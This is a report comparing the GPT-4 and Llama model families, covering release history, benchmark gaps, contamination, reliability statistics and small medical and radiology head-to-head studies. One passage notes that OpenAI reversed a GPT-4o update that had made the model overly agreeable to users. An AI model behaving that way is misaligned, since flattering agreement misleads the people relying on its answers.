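# GPT-4 and Llama on Practical Tasks: Benchmark Gaps and the Reliability Users See

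## The two model families and what is being compared

GPT-4 and Llama are two families of large language models, the kind of program that runs chatbots and many coding and writing tools. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has offered it only as a service, in which users send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. Meta had released the first Llama a few weeks earlier and, starting with the second version, let nearly anyone download and run the models. For about two years, the two families represented the choice between a closed product and an open one, and people often compared them, mostly by benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice exam with one point for each correct answer.

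Benchmark scores are an uneven guide to what the models are like to use. Two models can score within a point of each other and still feel quite different to use, because one pads every answer and the other declines harmless requests. Models that score twenty points apart on graduate-level physics can be equally good at writing a polite letter to a landlord. A benchmark gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark under the same conditions. This report examines how far such gaps predict the mistakes that users encounter.

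### One name, many models

Neither name refers to a single model. These are the main releases:

| Date | GPT-4 family (OpenAI) | Llama family (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | | LLaMA, 7B to 65B |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| July 2023 | | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, second preview ("0125") | |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, final version | Llama 3: 8B, 70B |
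| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B |
| December 2024 | | Llama 3.3 70B |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, research preview | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4: Scout (109B), Maverick (400B) |

The "B" in Llama model names stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that store what the model has learned. Meta publishes its models' parameter counts. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

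The gap between the two families depended on when they were compared. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4, it compared the model on each test with the best outside language model that had seen only a few worked examples and had not been tuned for that test. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, that model was LLaMA, which scored 84.2% against GPT-4's 95.3%. Sixteen months later, Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest model matched or beat a newer GPT-4 on nearly every test listed. Meta had used almost fifty times as much computation to train that model as it had for the largest Llama 2, and about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 1.8 trillion.

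GPT-4 also changed between versions. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, OpenAI reported 67.0% in 2023, while Meta's paper reports 86.6% for the January 2024 version. Part of that rise may come from the method, since OpenAI ran its 2023 benchmarks on the model before tuning it for chat. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the older version scored about a point higher.

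"GPT-4 versus Llama" covers many different comparisons. A 2023 study can find Llama 2 70B far behind GPT-4, a 2025 study can find Llama 3.1 405B level with GPT-4o, and both can be right because they tested different models. Even within one release, model size can determine which family scores higher. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 scored 51.9% at 8B, 68.0% at 70B and 73.8% at 405B, while GPT-4 (0125) scored 64.5%. The two larger Llama models beat GPT-4 on this test, but the 8B model, the one most people could run at home, scored well below it.

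### Where both lines stand in December 2026

Llama ended with version 4. Fortune (2026) described that release as "widely panned as a dud", and Llama 4's high ranking on a public voting site came from a special version that Meta had not released. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, which it presents as the first of a new series (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Digital Today, a Korean outlet, reported that Meta would keep the existing Llama models available but made no mention of developing them further.

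Muse Spark was at first available only as a cloud service. Meta returned to large downloadable models on 15 October 2026 with an 816B model, announced in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself.

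OpenAI has withdrawn its GPT-4 models in stages. It first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then brought it back after objections from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to move their work over and liked the older model's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still picked GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June.

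Developers, who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), have had access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-4 and the January 2024 preview. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the date for the June 2023 revision of GPT-4, the final GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o. In OpenAI's most recent list, the later GPT-4o versions, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain available until 14 January 2027, and the recommended replacement for all of them is a GPT-6 model.

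Anyone with the hardware can still download Llama 2 70B and repeat a test from 2023, but repeating the GPT-4 half would require a private arrangement with OpenAI. Findings about these models are now historical, though a large share of the direct comparisons between a closed and an open model family involve them.

### What shapes an answer

Llama is an open-weight family, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, though not the training data, and Meta's license restricts some uses. A downloaded model stays the same until someone changes it, but whoever runs it may retrain it, compress it to fit a smaller machine, or begin every conversation with standing instructions. So two services offering "Llama 3.1 70B" may behave differently.

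The changes to GPT-4 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record half a dozen updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025, then a reversal on 29 April 2025 because the latest update had made the model overly agreeable. The company wrote that users tended to prefer the August 2024 update, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. Developers could request a dated version and keep using it, but ChatGPT users got the current version, so a study that names only "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" does not identify which version it tested.

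Training has two stages, and the second has more effect on how a model feels to use. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't train it to do what a user asks. In post-training, often called instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Meta did this in several rounds for Llama 3. It released the first LLaMA without post-training, so comparing that model directly with the ChatGPT of that year is rather unfair.

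Tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal without changing its score. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to GPT-4 both before and after tuning, and the two versions did equally well on average. But developers use tuning to influence how long answers are, what tone they take and when the model declines to answer. A multiple-choice score may not reflect any of this, which partly explains why two models with the same score can be so different to use.

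A model's answers also depend partly on chance. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The same question asked twice will probably get different wording, and sometimes a different answer. A benchmark run that takes one answer per question therefore records only one of the answers the model might have given.

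### Capability, reliability and errors people see

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct answers across repeated tries, rewordings and similar tasks (not server uptime). Suppose one model always gets the same eight questions out of ten right, and another gets each of the ten right on four tries out of five. Both average 80%, but a regular user can learn which questions the first model gets wrong and has to check every answer from the second.

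In June 2025, OpenAI introduced o3-pro, a model built to reason at length before answering, and reported a stricter "4/4 reliability" test that gave credit for a question only if all four attempts were correct.

A user-visible error is a failure in the delivered answer that the person has to catch, repair or live with, such as an invented citation or code that does not run. An answer that declines or hedges (avoidance) can also fail the user, but it does a different kind of harm from a confident wrong answer, so the two need separate counts. Scoring rules leave out some visible failures. When OpenAI announced an update to a later model in March 2026, it named tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". The earlier *GPT-4 Technical Report* placed the model around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but also warned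 that it "is not fully reliable" because it made up facts and made mistakes in reasoning.

### The published gap

The scores below are percentages from Meta's July 2024 paper, the most convenient single source of scores for the two families. The "GPT-4" column refers to the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, not the March 2023 model. The GPT-4o column almost certainly refers to the original May 2024 version, since the next dated version came out in August.

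| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (0125) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five worked examples | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| MMLU, step-by-step reasoning | The same questions | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions, ten options each | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
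| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| MATH | Competition math | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| BFCL | Calling outside software tools | 88.5 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| MGSM | Grade-school math in several languages | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 |

Meta's full table has sixteen rows. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher than GPT-4 (0125) on fourteen of them, ties on one and scores lower on one. Against GPT-4o, it scores higher on nine and lower on seven, mostly by small margins. Going by these numbers, a user switching between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 should have noticed very little difference.

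The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Meta tested rival models itself where it could, compared its results with published scores, and used the higher one. This favored the rivals, but it also means that some columns may mix testing conditions. The two MMLU rows show how much conditions can matter, since GPT-4o leads by 1.8 points with one style of prompt and by 0.1 with the other. On HumanEval, Meta's margins of error are about five points either way, wider than any gap between the three models.

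Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, also makes the scores less reliable. Meta searched its pre-training text for overlaps and flagged 41% of GSM8K, though it estimated that the overlap had raised the 405B model's score by only 1.3 points. It flagged so much of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval that it could not estimate the effect on those scores. OpenAI had deliberately included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training.

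Meta also had human annotators compare pairs of answers to prompts from a collection of about 7,000, which the teams building the models had not seen. Nearly all the differences between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 (0125) fell within the margin of error, much as the benchmarks would suggest. Llama did better in longer conversations about reasoning and coding, but annotators preferred GPT-4 on prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. The multilingual benchmarks had favored Llama, which scored almost six points higher on MGSM and three points higher on a translated version of MMLU that included all three languages.

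Meta does not explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that the two benchmarks scored only right answers, and picking the right option in Spanish is a different skill from writing Spanish that a reader likes. The raters were also not neutral, since Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced their choices. Meta was already tuning its models for those qualities.

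## How a score difference translates into everyday errors

People notice a model's mistakes more than its successes, so it helps to convert scores into error rates. A model that scores 98% gets 2 questions in a hundred wrong, and one that scores 95% gets 5 wrong. The gap is three points, but the second model makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Someone who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong answer about every five days with the first model and every two days with the second. If the models scored 55% and 52% instead, the same three-point gap would mean 45 and 48 errors per hundred questions, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

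A small gap near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than a large one further down. In Meta's July 2024 comparison, Llama 3.1 405B led GPT-4 (0125) by only 2.6 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but GPT-4 made 1.8 times as many errors. On the competition problems of MATH, Llama led by 9.3 points, and GPT-4 made about 1.4 times as many errors.

Faulty questions also distort error ratios most when scores are high. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) cites an error rate of about 6.5% for the questions in MMLU, rising to 57% in its virology section. A model that scores 89% on that exam has 11 wrong answers per hundred, and several of them may be mistakes in the answer key, so an error ratio calculated from so few wrong answers is unreliable.

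### Jobs with many steps

Much everyday work consists of several steps, such as finding an invoice, copying the amount, converting the currency, and writing an email. Suppose that one wrong step spoils the whole job, and that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened in earlier steps. A job of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t.

| Steps in the job | Success at 98% per step | Success at 95% per step |
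|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% |

A gap of three points on one step becomes 22 points over ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show how many steps a job can have before the chance of success falls to a given level s. With accuracy p on each step, that number is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of success falls to 50% at about 34 steps when p is 98%, and at about 13 when p is 95%.

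The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently at a constant rate and that nobody repairs an error. Relaxing the second assumption narrows the gap. If the model or the user catches and fixes half of all errors, the two models' effective success rates per step are 99% and 97.5%, and they complete ten-step jobs correctly 90% and 78% of the time.

If errors are not independent, the 95% model's success rate on ten-step jobs can be higher or lower than the formula's 60%, even though its step accuracy is still 95%. If the errors cluster, so that the model gets every step wrong in one job in twenty and makes no errors in the rest, 95% of jobs succeed. If they are spread out so that no job contains more than one, half of all jobs contain an error and only 50% succeed.

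Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test how real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when any mistake counted as failing the whole run, even the best of this group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on.

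The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they planted more errors. The decline with a perfect history makes a flawless long job less likely than p^t would suggest, and the effect of earlier errors means that a job that has gone wrong tends to get worse. Models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by their own past mistakes. GPT-4 and Llama are the earlier kind of model, which has no separate reasoning stage.

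Researchers disagree about whether AI agents fail at a steady rate during realistic work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that they roughly do, so that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual success curves cannot establish whether it does. When tasks differ in difficulty, agents fail the hardest ones early, leaving the easier ones, and this produces the same curve as a model that becomes more reliable as it works.

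Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions of the task shared. Much of that drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. Even so, raising a model's single-question accuracy to the tenth power may overestimate its success on a ten-step job, because the same step may be harder inside a longer job.

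Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) take a more optimistic view in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that the correctness of a long answer depends on a few decision points, and that most of the words around them carry little risk. On that account, a ten-page report with two difficult judgments is closer to a two-step job than to a thousand-step one. The formula is still a useful rough warning that small differences grow, but its exact percentages hold only for jobs that fit its assumptions.

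### The same question, asked again

Two measures describe what happens when someone gives a model the same task several times. If the model gets a particular question right with probability p, and the k tries are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one try is correct
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k tries are correct

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all questions. With one try, both measures equal ordinary accuracy. As the number of tries k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

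Which measure matters depends on whether the user can recognize a right answer. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask for four versions of a function and keep one that works, so the relevant number is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. A company that lets a model handle refunds needs it to get every refund right on the first try. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for that second situation. It measures the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

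An accuracy of 95% is compatible with very different values of both. Here are three imaginary models that all score 95% on a single try:

| How the model gets to 95% | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every question right 95% of the time | 81% | almost 100% |
| 90% of questions always right, 10% right half the time | 91% | 99% |
| 95% of questions always right, 5% never | 95% | 95% |

Asking again will nearly always get a right answer from the first model but won't help with the last one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the mean pass rate alone does not show how the probability of success varies across tasks.

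*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, for any fixed average accuracy, uneven difficulty raises the chance that all k tries succeed (pass^k) and lowers the chance that at least one does (pass@k), compared with equal difficulty throughout. Real models' success rates do seem to vary between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome, against about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one try and about 25% of the time on all of eight. If the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded on all eight 2% of the time.

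Suppose a tester collects n answers to a question and c of them are correct. The usual estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For pass@k it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). With five correct answers out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four answers, and 5 of them contain no error, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. The shortcut of raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%.

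Over many questions, the shortcut overestimates pass^k. It underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed when it set out the counting method. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same two formulas, with six answers per question, to separate a model's best-case performance from its worst-case performance. The distinction can also change how models rank. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business workflows, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries and second when all twenty tries had to succeed.

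### A user's own mix of tasks

A user's questions usually differ from the benchmark's, although this section has so far assumed that they are alike. A benchmark average often weights its tests equally, while a person's work draws on the same abilities in quite different proportions. The accuracy that person sees is the average of the model's accuracy on each kind of request, weighted by that kind's share of their requests.

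In Meta's 2024 scores, GPT-4o beat Llama 3.1 405B by 2.8 points on MATH, while Llama led by 8 points on BFCL, the tool-calling test. If those scores carried over to real work, someone who did only competition math would see fewer errors with GPT-4o. For someone who did both kinds of task, the two models would make about the same number of errors if roughly one task in four was tool calling, and Llama would make fewer if the share was higher.

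To find out what mix of tasks people actually use chatbots for, Miller and Tang used a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to identify the tasks on which a chatbot could save the most time. They sorted these into six kinds of use, then checked the list against a dataset of over four million prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude. The hundred most common tasks in that dataset made up just over half of all use, and each fitted at least one of the six kinds.

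Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of that use and reviewing work to 58.9%. Generation (drafting and coming up with ideas) was relevant to 25.5%, information retrieval and summarization to 16.6% each, and data structuring, such as reformatting a reference list, to 4.0%. The shares overlap because a task can fall into more than one category. Fixing a program, for example, counts as both technical assistance and reviewing.

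AI companies reported benchmarks for only three of the six uses: technical assistance, information retrieval and summarization. A wider search turned up two suitable tests of generation. Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or data structuring, although reviewing was the second most common use.

The example below uses their shares, scaled down to total 100, to represent one person's mix of work. The two models and their scores are invented.

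| Use | Share of requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 35% | 90 | 86 |
| Reviewing work | 31% | 80 | 88 |
| Generation | 14% | 84 | 86 |
| Information retrieval | 9% | 92 | 86 |
| Summarization | 9% | 90 | 88 |
| Data structuring | 2% | 85 | 85 |

On the three uses that company benchmarks cover, model A averages 90.7 and model B 86.7, a four-point lead for A. On this person's own work, A gets 86.1% right and B gets 86.8%. B comes out ahead because it is better at reviewing, which those benchmarks don't test. B must be about six points better at reviewing for the two to tie. If they were equally good at it, A would lead by almost two points.

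The weights are open to question. They come from one company's chatbot, whose users write a lot of code, while Miller and Tang quote a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work are not in technical jobs. A teacher or a shop manager would have different percentages, perhaps with generation at the top. Miller and Tang also sorted the tasks by their own judgment. The precise shares hardly matter to an individual reader, who can substitute their own.

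If a single underlying ability drove all the scores, the better model would be better at everything, and reweighting would make little difference. The scores can look that way because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Kearns (2025) examined this idea in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case an ability such as reasoning.

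Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning puzzles. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the scores shared. An earlier study had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns concludes that this one mostly reflects model size, because it tracked parameter counts more closely than any other factor did.

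When Kearns included model size in the analysis and adjusted for scores leveling off near the top, the single factor split into three large ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was associated with simple counting and parsing, and the second with reasoning steps and sensitivity to things like sarcasm. The third, associated with tracking several changes in a row, appeared mainly in the largest models. All three still increased with model size, but at different points and rates.

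If that is right, average scores are good evidence of which model will be better at a particular job when the models differ greatly in size, as Llama 3.1 8B and 405B do, but weaker evidence when both are very large. However, the result comes from artificial, mostly multiple-choice puzzles, and the new model's advantage in predicting scores on unseen puzzles was not statistically significant. Kearns's method also needs parameter counts, so it can't be applied to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI never published.

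### How many questions it takes to see a gap

Even when the questions suit the user perfectly, there may be too few of them to show which model is more reliable. If a model that is right 98% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time each answer twenty questions, the better model makes fewer mistakes only about half the time. The two tie in roughly a third of such trials, and the worse model makes fewer mistakes in one out of seven.

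Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool. For a model with accuracy p on n questions it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two models that answered separate sets of questions, it is

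√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. With 20 questions per model and true accuracies of 90% and 80%, the standard error is 11 points and the margin is about 22. A real gap of ten points disappears in that, which is a problem for most people's personal test sets.

By the same arithmetic, HumanEval has wide margins of error because it has only 164 problems. The margin for the difference between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 (0125) is about 7 points there. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, it is under 2 points, so Llama's 9.3-point lead is far too large to be an accident of which questions were in the test.

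Using the same questions for both models helps a great deal. Some questions are hard for every model, and when both models face them, that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the set of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The gain depends on the correlation between the two models' results, written ρ, and the required number of questions is

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

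The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it is real (80% power). When the models answer separate questions, ρ is zero.

| True accuracies | Questions per model, separate sets | Same questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | about 100 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 | about 350 |
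| 98% and 95% | about 590 | about 320 |
| 88% and 87% | about 17,200 | about 8,600 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with the usual 80% power. For example, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with over 10,000 questions, and the difference was significant under one standard statistical test but not another.

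Pairing two models' scores question by question can change the verdict on a whole comparison. Evan Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH and trails by about three on both HumanEval and MGSM. Only its lead on MATH is larger than chance can easily explain, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests. HumanEval has too few questions to rule out chance. MGSM is less informative than its 2,500 questions suggest, because it consists of 250 problems translated into ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. On real results from Anthropic's models, allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error.

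Asking the same questions again only partly substitutes for adding new ones. In one of Evan Miller's examples, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two answers per question removes a third of the score's variance (the square of the standard error), and averaging four removes half. More repeats can't remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

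The standard formulas also become unreliable in small tests, where people need them most. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The researchers recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

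All of these margins account only for error from the draw of questions and treat everything else about the test as fixed. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of ten fruits, 500 times for each version of the task. It was right 89.0% of the time, with a margin of 2.7 points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 96.6%. When they kept the original wording but made mangoes more common in the lists, it dropped to 70.2%. Testing more lists of the first kind would have narrowed the margin around 89.0%, but it would not have shown how much accuracy changed with the prompt's order or the lists' contents.

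## Head-to-head studies on professional tasks

A head-to-head study gives both models the same tasks and scores their answers by the same rule. Researchers have run such studies on diagnosis, hospital reports, office work and programming, which are closer to everyday use than exam questions are. But most samples are small, and several studies treated the two models differently in ways that affect the result.

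### GPT-4 against Llama 2

In 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of the models people could download. *AgentBench* (2023) tested models as agents, which carry out a job over many steps by operating software or acting in a simulated setting. GPT-4 had the best result on six of the eight sets of tasks and completed 78% of the simulated household chores. Models available only through a company's service had an average overall score of 2.15, compared with 0.51 for downloadable models. The best downloadable model was Code Llama 34B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta made for programming. It scored 0.96, below GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4's cheaper predecessor.

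The gap looked smaller in medical advice. Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2*, took 110 cases from German medical casebooks, translated them into English and rewrote them in a patient's words. They asked GPT-4 for up to five likely diagnoses and up to five examinations. In a new conversation, they gave it the diagnosis and asked for up to five treatments. Two physicians rated every answer from 1 to 5, and GPT-4's median rating was 4.5 on all three tasks.

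Llama 2 came out after the researchers had collected GPT-4's answers, so they added it as a side study on only 18 of the 110 cases. They ranked the cases by GPT-4's total score and took its three best and three worst from each of three groups: rare, less frequent and frequent diseases. These are the median totals, out of a possible 15:

| Cases | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
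| GPT-4's nine best | 14.5 | 14.0 | 12.25 | 11.75 |
| GPT-4's nine worst | 11.0 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 8.5 |

Choosing cases this way biases the comparison, because GPT-4's score on a case depends partly on the case's difficulty and partly on luck, such as the wording it happened to produce and how strictly the physicians read it. If two equally good models both average 12 on every case, with some random variation, the second will still average 12 on the cases where the first happened to score 14, so it will seem two points worse. It will seem two points better if the chosen cases are those where the first happened to score 10.

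So the top row of the table probably exaggerates GPT-4's lead and the bottom row probably understates it, and these biases may not cancel out. Llama 2 7B trailed by 2.25 points on GPT-4's best cases and by 0.75 on its worst, but the selection of cases alone could produce that pattern. Llama 2 70B trailed by 2.75 and 2.5 points, which is harder to explain by selection. But the smaller Llama outscored the larger one in both rows, which may well be noise because each row has only nine cases.

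The selection also left out the 92 cases on which GPT-4 did neither especially well nor especially badly, which are the ones most like an ordinary question. Sandmann and colleagues called the Llama models "slightly inferior" but ran no significance test on them. Llama 2 probably trailed GPT-4 on this work, but the study can't show by how much. Eighteen cases drawn at random would have given a rough but fair estimate.

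In one of the cases, all the language models missed dermatomyositis, a rare disease of the skin and muscles, while a non-expert using Google search earned an almost perfect rating.

### Examples in the prompt

Much office and research work consists of turning free text into a table. *Is Open-Source There Yet?* (Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this task using chest X-ray reports. The models classified each report by whether it mentioned findings such as pneumonia or a fracture. The test used 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, with 13 possible findings, and 450 from the public ImaGenome dataset, with four.

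The researchers ran every model twice, first with instructions only and then with a few labeled reports added to the prompt. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings it reports. The scores below pool all the labels in a set, and a perfect score is 100.

| Reports | Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4's lead |
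|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 13 findings | Instructions only | 97.5 | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| Hospital, 13 findings | With four examples | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.8 |
| Public, 4 findings | Instructions only | 97.5 | 97.2 | 0.3 |
| Public, 4 findings | With two examples | 98.4 | 97.0 | 1.4 |

The examples cut GPT-4's lead on the hospital's reports by two thirds, because Llama 2 improved and GPT-4 did not. Llama 2 13B gained more than the 70B model on these reports, rising from 90.8 to 95.6. On the public reports, the examples helped GPT-4 and made Llama 2 slightly worse, so the gap grew.

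One possible reason for the difference is that the hospital task had more conventions to learn. Dorfner and colleagues note that radiologists often describe some of the 13 findings without using the label's word. One of these is consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Llama 2 70B scored 51 on consolidation without examples and 66 with them, while GPT-4 scored 87 and 90. An example can show a model what such a label covers. This doesn't explain why Llama 2 didn't improve with examples on the public reports.

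The gap may look larger to a user than the pooled scores suggest. These scores seem to count correct "no" labels, since Llama 2 70B's pooled score on the public reports is higher than its score on any of the four findings. If so, a score of 97.5 means about 2.5% of labels are wrong. With 13 labels per report, GPT-4 would make roughly one mistake in every three reports when prompted without examples, and Llama 2 70B would make two. With examples, Llama 2 would make about four mistakes for every three of GPT-4's.

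GPT-4's lead is larger in an average that gives each finding equal weight, however rare. By that measure, it led on the hospital's reports by 8.9 points without examples and 4.6 with them. This average would matter more than the pooled one to a researcher collecting cases of a rare finding.

Dorfner and colleagues concluded that examples can bring downloadable models "on par with GPT-4". That slightly overstates the result for Llama 2 70B alone, which still trailed by a statistically significant 0.8 points. A majority vote among Llama 2 70B and two other downloadable models, Mixtral and Qwen, did match GPT-4, scoring 97.1. The conditions favored GPT-4, however, because the researchers wrote their prompts for it first and adapted them later, and they compressed Llama 2 70B to fit on a single graphics card.

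Anyone who downloads Llama can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that this could improve the open models' results, but neither they nor Dorfner's team tried it. The closest evidence is from CheXbert, an older, more specialized program that its developers had trained to label chest X-ray reports. It scored 95.9 on the public reports, higher than Llama 2 13B given only instructions, but 88.5 on the hospital's reports, lower than every general-purpose model in the study. Specialized training can help on familiar material but not elsewhere, though CheXbert's lower score may also reflect the nine additional findings it had to label in the hospital set.

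### Diagnosis with Llama 3.1 and Llama 4

Two small studies of Llama 3.1 in medicine reached opposite rankings. *ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA 3.1* (Sami, Samad and colleagues, 2024) tested both models on 79 multiple-choice questions from a pediatric radiology textbook, excluding those that relied on an image. GPT-4 Turbo answered 70 correctly (88.6%) and Llama 3.1 answered 61 (77.2%), so Llama made twice as many mistakes.

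The 11.4-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 23 points by the formula for separate question sets given earlier. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which questions each model missed. Sami and colleagues published only totals and ran no significance test. GPT-4 Turbo missed nine questions. The gap is statistically significant by the exact form of the usual paired test if Llama got four or fewer of those nine right, but not if it got more.

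A bigger problem is that they did not give the size of the Llama model. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 differ widely in ability, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo beat Meta's best model or one small enough to run on a laptop. The results by topic are based on too few questions to help. The "100%" and "50%" reported for chest radiology, for example, are based on two questions.

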